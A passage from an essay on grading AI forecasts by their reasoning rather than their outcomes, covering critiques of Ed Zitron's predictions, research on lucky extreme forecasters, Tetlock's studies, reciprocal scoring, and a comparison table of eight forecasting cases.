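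A grader could have faulted the Gemini prediction before the result was known, because if Google was desperate enough to put AI into everything, it could easily have given Gemini 500 million users that way. Luu found similar flaws elsewhere and concluded that Zitron's reasons were as bad as his predictions. In 2024, for example, Zitron argued that hallucinations were about as rare as they would get, which would limit what AI could do. Luu had already noted that year that a program could catch many of a model's coding errors by running the code and making the model try again until the code passed its tests.

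Luu also repeats a finding by the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Zitron had estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion and suggested that the company's own figures were suspicious. Lee found that Zitron's spreadsheet counted some days twice and left out others. Correcting these mistakes brought Zitron's estimate into agreement with Anthropic's figures.

The review has limits of its own. For the study of futurists, Luu read whole books to collect predictions. For this review, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, without asking for good or bad ones, then read or skimmed the linked posts and corrected ChatGPT's misreadings. Nobody can tell which predictions ChatGPT missed. Luu was the only grader, was working on four hours' sleep, and expected the review to contain several errors. One reader has pointed out that a prediction Luu took to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5.

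Luu also left out predictions that could hardly fail. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse within 12 to 24 months or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Leaving this prediction out lowers Zitron's hit rate, but including it would have given him credit for very little. These problems would affect an exact percentage, but none of them will probably reverse the verdict, because the failures Luu describes in detail are clear.

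Zitron doesn't seem to have answered Luu directly. According to Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, when Vanity Fair asked him about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in those two years. But Luu found that most of Zitron's forecasts after November 2025 either had no way to fail or weren't due yet, so they don't show that he has become more careful.

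The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, from April 2026, instead criticizes Zitron for keeping his conclusion after businesses started using AI. In 2024 he had argued that they weren't using it and that it wouldn't improve enough to change that. When they did start, he put more weight on accusations of fraud. He also holds it against the industry both that it is building too many data centers and that many of them are late or canceled, although every cancellation makes a glut less likely.

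Keeping a conclusion while replacing the reasons for it suggests that the conclusion never depended on the original reasons. The new reasons may still be good. Zitron's argument in *Concentration Risk* requires only that customers run out of money, not that there is fraud or that models stall. It deserves a better grade than any of his arguments that Luu examined in detail.

### Why one correct call proves little

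If AI crashes, Zitron will be famous for predicting it. Denrell and Fang (2010) found in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that successfully predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They built a formal model of forecasting and compared it with two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters.

According to a critical review on the website Daily Speculations, the survey data ran from mid-2002 to mid-2005. Denrell and Fang counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20 percent above or below the average forecast. Forecasters who did better on extreme outcomes tended to have larger errors overall, with a correlation of 0.53. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell reports that the analyst who made the most correct extreme calls (six) had the worst record. That analyst's forecasts were off by 41.5 percent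 on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others.

Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, who came closest in the last survey by predicting high inflation. Sohn had visited a California company that couldn't make $250 jeans fast enough to meet demand, and concluded that people must have plenty of money. In the two previous surveys, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Suppose, for example, that crashes come in one year out of ten, and that there are 100 commentators, none of whom can tell when one is coming. Ten are alarmists, who predict a crash in half of all years, and the other 90 predict one in only 2 percent of years. When a crash comes, about five alarmists and two of the others will have predicted it. Alarmists are a tenth of the commentators but nearly three-quarters of those who predicted the crash. Over the long run, the alarmists are wrong in half of all years, and the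 others are wrong in about 12 percent.

Judging forecasters only after disasters makes this worse. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every ideal forecast. The extremist's average error was far larger across all outcomes (2.51 versus 0.64) but smaller on the highest 5 percent (1.16 versus 1.35).

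The reviewer on Daily Speculations makes a fair objection that three years of data is very little. The reviewer also objects that people who stray far from the average forecast will naturally have large errors, but this hardly counts against Denrell and Fang, because it is the mechanism they propose.

A better objection is that some bold forecasters do know more. Denrell replies that a successful bold prediction doesn't signal competence "at all", and that even two are probably a fluke. That is too strong as a general rule. Suppose ten of the 90 cautious commentators have good information, so they predict a crash in 60 percent of the years that have one and in only 5 percent of other years. When a crash comes, about six of them will have predicted it, along with five alarmists and one or two lucky guessers. A correct prediction would then raise the chance that a commentator is well informed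 from 10 percent to almost 50 percent.

The number of false alarms separates the well informed from the alarmists. If five quiet years came before the crash, about three-quarters of the people who called it and had raised no false alarm would be well informed, while over 99 percent of those who had raised three or more would be alarmists. The Argument links to six occasions on which Zitron wrote that the bubble was about to burst. They all came within about two years and rest on much the same argument, so they aren't six independent failures, but they place him much closer to the alarmists.

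Someone who keeps predicting a crash will eventually be right. If the chance of a crash is 15 percent a year, the chance of at least one is 56 percent within five years and 80 percent within ten. Scoring every year's forecast removes this advantage. If a skeptic had given an 80 percent chance of a crash in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and one came in the third year, the skeptic's average Brier score would be 0.44. That is worse than the 0.26 for someone who said 15 percent every year, including the year of the crash.

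Zitron could reply that he was saying AI was overvalued, which can be true for years before prices fall. A grader can test this by comparing prices after the crash with prices when he first gave the warning. If shares double after the warning and then fall by 40 percent, they are still 20 percent above their price at the time of the warning, and anyone who sold then on his advice would have done better to hold.

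### Telling one crash from another

In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, the Bank of England also warned about AI, calling the industry's financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Faisal (2026) reports in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. The Bank put the potential exposure of six companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, at just over $4 trillion. That figure covers their debts, leases, guarantees and promised purchases, and isn't a forecast of losses. The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

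The Bank and Zitron largely agree about circular financing. But the Bank thinks AI investment is supporting economic growth, and it doesn't claim that the technology has stalled or that demand is fake. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, described risks that could arise if, for example, markets overestimate returns, profits arrive late or the public loses trust, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

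The Bank also repeats its warnings. The News International's *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability* (2026) describes a similar one from July, before the falls in autumn. Repetition harms the Bank's record less, because it never said that a crash was about to happen. But a crash would earn it little credit for accuracy, because it gave no date or probability and so could not have been proved wrong. It would deserve credit for its reasons if the trouble spread in the way it described.

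The details of a crash would help show whose explanation was better. The Bank doesn't predict which companies will fail or what will happen to the use of AI, so the last column is an inference from its warning:

| What to look at | If Zitron is right that real demand is too small | If fragile financing is the main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | From 2027, as the computing bills come due | Whenever lenders or investors lose confidence |
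| Trigger | OpenAI or Anthropic can't pay | Late profits, or trouble in one part of the credit market |
| First to fail | AI startups and the two labs, then suppliers such as Oracle | Companies with too much debt, even if their customers are paying |
| Unused computing power | Stays idle | Other customers rent it at lower prices |
| Use of AI afterwards | Shrinks as subsidies end | Keeps growing |

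Oracle is in the table because Zitron has made specific claims about it. In *The AI Industry Is Losing*, from June 2026, he puts Oracle's debt at $129.5 billion and argues that its survival depends on OpenAI spending a promised $300 billion. If Oracle failed because OpenAI couldn't pay, he would deserve credit for that argument. But it wouldn't settle the larger question, because OpenAI might be unable to pay either because it had too few customers or because it had promised to spend too much on serving the many it had.

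AI use after a crash is probably the most informative thing to watch. Suppose a grader thinks use has a 15 percent chance of being higher two years after a crash if Zitron's explanation is right, and a 75 percent chance if fragile financing was the cause. Growth would then favor the financing explanation by a likelihood ratio of 5, and no growth would favor Zitron's by 3.4. Zitron has also given a rough figure to check, telling Vanity Fair that without the financial engineering, language models are "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry". His own estimate of the AI industry's 2026 revenue is about $100 billion.

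### Why a crash would not mean that models had stalled

Rapid progress in AI could help cause a crash, because share prices depend on the profits investors expect, and those can fall while the technology improves. The Argument estimates that AI at the level of GPT-4 now costs about a thousandth of what it did when GPT-4 came out. Customers benefit from this, but it may badly hurt a company that borrowed money on the assumption that prices would hold. The Argument also cites an Epoch AI analysis of GPT-5, which found that OpenAI made money from running the model, but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before a newer one replaced it.

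The dot-com crash followed this pattern. Investors in companies such as Pets.com lost most of their money, but the internet became at least as important as they had hoped. Luu similarly argues that even if OpenAI and Anthropic became worthless, the models they had already built would still change a good deal.

A crash would be a little more likely if models had stopped improving, so it is some evidence that they have. Suppose it would be twice as likely. A grader who has compared models from 2024 with current ones might put the chance that they stopped improving in 2024 at 1 percent, and a crash would raise that to only about 2 percent. Testing the models directly is far more informative than looking at share prices.

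A crash could also slow AI progress by cutting off the money for training new models. If models stopped improving in 2028 because funding ran out in 2027, Zitron's claim that they had already peaked in 2024 would still be false.

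## How to grade the reasons behind a forecast

Unlike Zitron's forecast of a crash, most AI forecasts that people argue about have already come true or failed. Grading the reasons behind them takes a procedure that keeps the outcome out of sight for as long as possible:

1. Find the text as the forecaster published it, with its date.
2. Write down the probability it states, or the range it implies.
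3. List the premises, including any that the argument needs but leaves out.
4. Grade each premise on the evidence available at that date.
5. Check each premise against what happened later.
6. Ask whether the outcome would have followed without the premises.
7. Work out what the same reasons predict next, and check that too.

Graders should finish step 4, and put their marks in writing, before anyone discusses the outcome.

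### A worked example

Ines, the invented skeptic who trusted a legal survey, predicted in 2015 that no robotaxi service would be running at the start of 2020. Suppose she put the probability at 95 percent. Her stated premise was that every American state would forbid driverless cars until 2022. She also assumed, without saying so, that no company would openly run an illegal taxi service.

Both premises had good support in 2015, since the survey was careful and its source was usually reliable. If she thought the survey was 90 percent likely to be right, and that robotaxis had an even chance if it was wrong, the chance of no service was 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95 percent. Her reasons supported the number she gave, so she scores well at step 4.

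At step 5 the survey turns out to be wrong. Without it Ines would have been back at 50 percent, so her forecast depended almost entirely on that premise, and the outcome came about for a reason she hadn't considered. At step 7, the survey also implied that there would be no service at the start of 2021, when Waymo was already selling rides in Phoenix. Ines's reasons therefore get a high mark when judged as of 2015 and a low one when judged today. The grader should keep both marks, because their average would not be accurate for either date.

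Step 6 also catches premises that are true but irrelevant. Suppose a skeptic predicted that a chain of robot-run restaurants would lose money in 2020 because the robots kept breaking down. The robots did break down, but the chain lost money because the pandemic had closed its restaurants.

Unstated premises are usually the hardest part of an argument to grade. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of the philosopher John Lucas, who argued that AI is impossible. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a "Gödel sentence", a true statement that the system can't prove, and Lucas thought that people can see the truth of such sentences while machines can't. His argument assumes, without saying so, that a real computer program is more like an ideal system that instantly proves everything provable than like a fallible person. Once this assumption is stated, people can argue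 about it directly. Armstrong and colleagues extract only the testable prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI, which is much weaker than saying AI is impossible.

Graders will be tempted to extract a stronger prediction than the author made if they dislike the argument, or a safer one if they like it. Habryka's inversion test helps with vague predictions at step 2, and the counterfactual resiliency check helps at step 3 when the argument is just a trend line.

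### Who should grade

Forecasters shouldn't grade their own reasons, as Kurzweil showed when he rated his own predictions 86 percent correct. A sensible minimum is three graders, one who knows the subject well and two who lean in opposite directions on AI. Someone other than the graders should remove the forecaster's name and collect evidence from before the forecast. If the graders' marks differ widely, the grading report should say so.

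Hiding the outcome is harder, because anyone grading Dreyfus on translation in 2026 knows that computers now translate well. For obscure forecasts, such as a 1987 promise that an insurance company would automate its claims office, the organizer can borrow Fischhoff's design. The organizer warns the graders that some of the endings they will read are false, then tells half of them that the project worked and the other half that it failed. If one half gives the reasons an average of 2.1 out of 3 and the other half gives them 1.4, hindsight could account for much of the gap, and the panel should distrust its marks for famous forecasts at least as much.

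A language model could grade hundreds of arguments in an afternoon, but its training data may include the outcomes. The organizer should test it by changing the author's name, the ending or the length of an argument and checking whether the grades change. A model whose training data stops before the outcome would be a better grader, but this is possible only for recent forecasts, not for those from 1965.

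### Do reasons predict accuracy?

Grading the reasons behind a forecast is worth the trouble only if forecasters' reasoning is related to their accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this connection for almost 20 years and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In a typical question, experts divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position.

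In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock summarize a study in which about 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts made some 28,000 predictions. The average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a formula that predicted more of the same. The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events they were 90 percent sure of happened about 70 percent of the time.

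The better experts differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their political ideology or qualifications. Tetlock called one group hedgehogs, after an old saying that the hedgehog knows one big thing. They applied a single idea to many subjects, often called outcomes certain or impossible, and said "moreover" more than "however". The others, whom he called foxes, drew on many sources and often changed direction mid-argument. The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while the foxes did better than that and sometimes beat the formula, though not by much.

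This finding is about averages, and people have made too much of it. Gardner and Tetlock grant in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that hedgehogs account for a disproportionate share of the spectacular successes, though they also raise many false alarms. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024) that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. In a draft of that paper, they complain that reviewers of Tetlock's 2005 book often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

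In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues used software to score forecasters' written rationales from tournaments run by an American intelligence research agency. One question asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range ballistic missile between June 20 and September 30, 2019. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. The second rationale takes the outside view by using a comparison class, which is a set of similar past cases.

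The software also measured "dialectical complexity", which is how far a rationale weighs opposing arguments instead of just adding supporting ones. In 27,507 rationales written by 485 online workers in 2019, accuracy had a correlation of 0.20 with dialectical complexity and 0.18 with the use of comparison classes. In an earlier set of 69,263 forecasts, from a project that included superforecasters, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.32.

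These effects are real but modest. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.32 means that, of two forecasters picked at random, the one who uses more comparison classes is also the more accurate about 60 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.20, the figure is 56 percent. Correlations this size are useful for choosing among hundreds of forecasters, but they are little help in judging any single argument. The true connection may be somewhat stronger, because the software measured the use of comparison classes imprecisely. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.52 with human ratings.

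Tentative language turned out to be a poor guide to accuracy. The use of words such as "perhaps" had a correlation of 0.17 with accuracy in the 2019 data, but almost none in the earlier data. Training in probability made forecasters more accurate and their writing less tentative.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI. Only 15 of the 399 questions in the 2019 tournament were about technology, and the average question was open for 97 days. Tournament rationales are also often hasty. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that organizers need 30 or more questions to identify the best forecasters, which leaves forecasters little time for each. Some forecasters spent longer preparing a talk about their methods than on a typical question.

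Organizers can also reward reasons separately. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* describes a small tournament in which Joseph Matveyenko had the best accuracy score from May through September, while Chris Adams wrote the best rationale in September. You'd expect different winners when correlations are as low as those Karvetski and colleagues found.

### The excuses of failed forecasters

Tetlock also went back to experts whose predictions had failed. Many of them defended their original views, and the same few excuses kept coming up. A grader can't dismiss these, because each is sometimes true:

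| Excuse | When a grader should accept it |
| --- | --- |
| "The conditions I assumed never came about" | The forecaster stated those conditions beforehand |
| "I was almost right" | Independent evidence shows it was close, such as an election decided by a few hundred votes |
| "Only the timing was off" | The event has since happened, or is clearly nearer |
| "It was the right mistake to make" | The forecaster said at the time that the aim was to warn people, not to estimate a probability |

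North Korea launched no missile of the required range before the deadline of September 30, 2019, but it launched one on October 2. Someone who had put the chance at 70 percent gets a poor Brier score, 0.49, but could fairly say that only the timing was off. The excuse would be much weaker from someone who had said 70 percent every quarter since the start of 2018, because that person had already been wrong six times. The grader should also check whether forecasters who want credit for being almost right accept less credit for forecasts that only narrowly came out right.

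A better test is how much a failed forecast changes the forecaster's mind. Suppose an expert is 80 percent confident in a theory that gave an event a 20 percent chance, while the rival theory gave it 60 percent. If the event happens, the odds on the expert's theory should fall from 4:1 to 4:3, lowering the expert's confidence to 57 percent. Collins reports that when events surprised them, Tetlock's foxes changed their confidence by about 59 percent of the amount they should have under this kind of calculation, and the hedgehogs by only 19 percent. In this example, the fox would end up at about 67 percent and the hedgehog at 76.

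### Conditional forecasts agreed in advance

Excuses are harder to make if opponents agree on the terms beforehand. Gardner and Tetlock imagine advocates on both sides of a debate writing down what they expect to happen, what evidence will settle the question, and when they would agree to say "I was wrong". Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens first, are the most useful kind for testing reasons.

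Such a forecast could have separated Nadia and Carl, who both expected no robotaxis by 2020. Suppose someone had asked them in 2015 how likely a company would be to sell driverless rides by the end of 2020 if its test cars met hardly any new road situations by the end of 2018. Nadia, whose evidence was about those situations, might say 60 percent. Carl, who thinks machines cannot see, might say 2 percent. If a company meets the condition, the likelihood ratio is 30 in Nadia's favor if it sells rides and about 2.5 in Carl's if it doesn't. If no company meets the condition, they learn nothing, so opponents should choose conditions that are fairly likely to be met.

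Few public bets on AI work this way. Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed in advance how much an olympiad gold would count for, but not what kind of progress toward it would support each of them. To test Marcus's claim about Claude Code more directly, he and an opponent could each forecast how far its success rate would fall if Anthropic ran the same model without the hand-written rules.

The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs by arguing that they had done badly because Tetlock asked for unconditional forecasts, when their strength is understanding what leads to what. In their reply on Cato Unbound, Gardner and Tetlock say this idea is worth testing but very hard to test. If something close to the condition happens and the predicted result doesn't follow, the forecaster can always say that the condition wasn't quite met. Opponents therefore need a judge to decide whether the condition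 was met, as well as whether the predicted result followed.

A conditional forecast can also mislead people about causes. In an example from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still predict more deaths if the government orders people to wear them, because governments are more likely to do that when an epidemic is bad. Likewise, someone who thinks safety laws prevent AI accidents might expect more accidents if Congress passes one, because Congress would pass it in response to a run of accidents. To avoid this, Karger and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a policy started immediately, with everything else unchanged. But governments rarely carry out the exact policy in the question, and even when they do, nobody sees what would have happened without it.

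### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues developed reciprocal scoring to reward good answers to questions that no event will settle. They divide skilled forecasters into groups that can't communicate with each other, and reward each person for coming close to another group's median forecast. If you expect the other group to be careful and well informed, your best guess at its median is the forecast you would reach through careful work of your own.

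They describe this with a simple model. Let T be a forecaster's best estimate of the truth and G be what the forecaster expects the others to say. If the forecaster cares about the truth with weight a and about the prize with weight b, the best forecast to submit is

(aT + bG) / (a + b)

When G equals T, the best forecast to submit is T, so the forecaster has no reason to be dishonest. But if the forecaster thinks the true answer is 50 percent, expects the others to say 30 percent, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, the best forecast to submit is 35 percent. Forecasters could also agree without doing any work, since a group in which everyone guesses zero would match perfectly. Karger and colleagues argue that this kind of agreement won't last if people know that at least one forecaster is doing serious work and expect serious work to lead to the same answer.

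Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities for June 30, 2021, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. Some could win a prize for accuracy, some could win one for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win one only by random draw. The accuracy and matching prizes both improved accuracy by about the same amount compared with the control group. The accuracy prize did slightly better when the researchers scored people's full ranges of uncertainty instead of their single best guesses.

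In a separate study, two teams of proven forecasters estimated in the summer of 2020 how many American lives 13 Covid policies would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their pooled forecast was about 280,000 Covid deaths in 2020, but the country recorded almost 379,000. They forecast about 110,000 deaths for 2021, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

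The method's main weakness is that when both groups share an error, they earn high scores for matching each other. If the 2022 tournament had scored its olympiad question this way, a superforecaster who guessed that the others would say about 2 percent would have scored very well. Using AI experts as the second group would have helped only a little, since they also gave a figure under 10 percent.

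Reciprocal scoring can still show whether people understand their opponents. Karger and colleagues' 2025 paper on that tournament found that people who were strongly convinced of AI's risks overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of those risks. This shows that they misjudged what others believed, but not that they were wrong about AI.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes similar measures for how insightful an explanation is. For example, one panel could grade a set of arguments, and a second panel could be rewarded for predicting those grades. Graders would then have less reason to follow their personal tastes, but this wouldn't correct a bias that both panels share.

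### Fluent writing, silent experts and false reasons

Graders may reward good writing rather than good reasoning. Length alone could mislead them, since longer rationales scored much higher for both comparison classes and complexity in the data that Karvetski and colleagues used. Forecasters also write for whoever is grading them. In one experiment, organizers told some forecasters that they would be judged by how well their rationales followed a set of guidelines. Those forecasters wrote rationales about 21 words longer, but their accuracy improved by only 0.04 standard deviations, less than half the gain from training.

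A partial remedy is for someone outside the panel to rewrite each argument as a plain list of premises, with the evidence for each, before the graders see it. This removes most of the style and makes the author harder to recognize. Because a rewriter could improve or spoil an argument, two people should rewrite each one separately, and the panel should compare the marks for the two versions.

Experts may also have sound judgment that they can't put into words. Dreyfus was right that people recognize a face without being able to say how, and an engineer may sense in the same way that a project is in trouble. But this kind of judgment needs practice with quick feedback. Gardner and Tetlock note that weather forecasters and professional bridge players are among the best calibrated groups researchers have studied, and weather forecasters soon find out whether it rained. Someone who predicts the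 state of AI ten years ahead gets almost no such practice. When an expert can't explain a forecast, the grader should write "no reasons given" rather than give a bad mark, and rely on the expert's record with similar questions if there is one.

The hardest objection is that a forecaster's stated reasons may not be the real ones. Karvetski and colleagues have some evidence on this. In one year, forecasters also ticked a box to say whether they had considered a comparison class. The ticks correlated 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the software's scoring of the rationales, and the two measures agreed poorly. So a grader should prefer what people wrote while forecasting to their later descriptions of how they did it.

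Even the reasons given in the original forecast could be rationalizations. The best evidence for whether to trust the forecaster again is what they do when a premise fails. When businesses started using AI, Zitron replaced his reasons and kept his conclusion. Caplan sharply cut his estimate of winning his exam bet after a single exam, so the reasons he gave were probably his real ones.

### The eight cases side by side

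"Reasons then" grades the reasons on the evidence available when the forecaster gave them, and "Reasons now" on what people knew by late 2026.

| Case | Prediction | Outcome | Reasons then | Reasons now | Kind of luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Digital computers won't master everyday language | Looked right for decades, then failed | Good on translation, weak on all digital computers | Right about hand-written rules, wrong about machines | Right about chess in 1967 despite a false explanation |
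| *Perceptrons* and Lighthill, 1969–73 | Multilayer networks and general-purpose robots lead nowhere | Both stalled, then neural networks took over AI | Sound proofs, weaker hunches | Proofs hold, hunch about networks refuted | The forecasts helped cause the stall |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Hundreds of dated claims, including human-level AI by 2029 | Mixed for 2009, poor for 2019, open for 2029 | Good on computing trends, weak on a law of history | Computing grew, but brain scans didn't supply the algorithms | Two errors could cancel out and give the right year |
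| Hinton, 2016 | AI will outdo radiologists in five or ten years, so stop training them | Advice wrong, software forecast partly right | Good on software, careless about the job | Software much better, job still protected | Some skeptics were right because a step they hadn't doubted failed |
| Brooks, 2018 | Robots and driverless cars will take longer than companies say | Mostly right, with one taxi prediction in dispute | Good | Hold for cars and robots, not for chatbots | Any delay helps a "no earlier than" date |
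| Superforecasters, 2022 | A 2.3 percent chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Fair for doubt, poor for 2.3 percent | Obstacles to general AI didn't block exams | One surprise in the pace of AI spoiled several forecasts at once |
| Marcus, from 2020 | Networks trained on text will stay unreliable | Errors continue, but most of his examples now work | Fair, though a rival explanation fitted too | At least one premise seems wrong | Little, since many of his predictions were safe |
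| Zitron, from 2024 | The AI industry will collapse financially | Undecided, though shares have fallen | Poor on progress and demand, better on who pays | Claim of stalled progress refuted, financing worries remain | Repeated warnings will coincide with a crash if one comes |

The cases differ most in when a grader could have found the main mistake. Hinton and the superforecasters could have found theirs at the time by asking a simple question, and Papert was challenging Dreyfus's claim about computers within three years. The evidence for the rival explanation to Marcus's mostly came from models that didn't exist when he wrote, so it should lower his grade for 2020 much less than his grade for today. Brooks is the only one whose main reasons earn nearly the same grade for when he wrote as for today. Minsky, Papert and Lighthill need a correction that the others hardly need, because funders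 listened to them.
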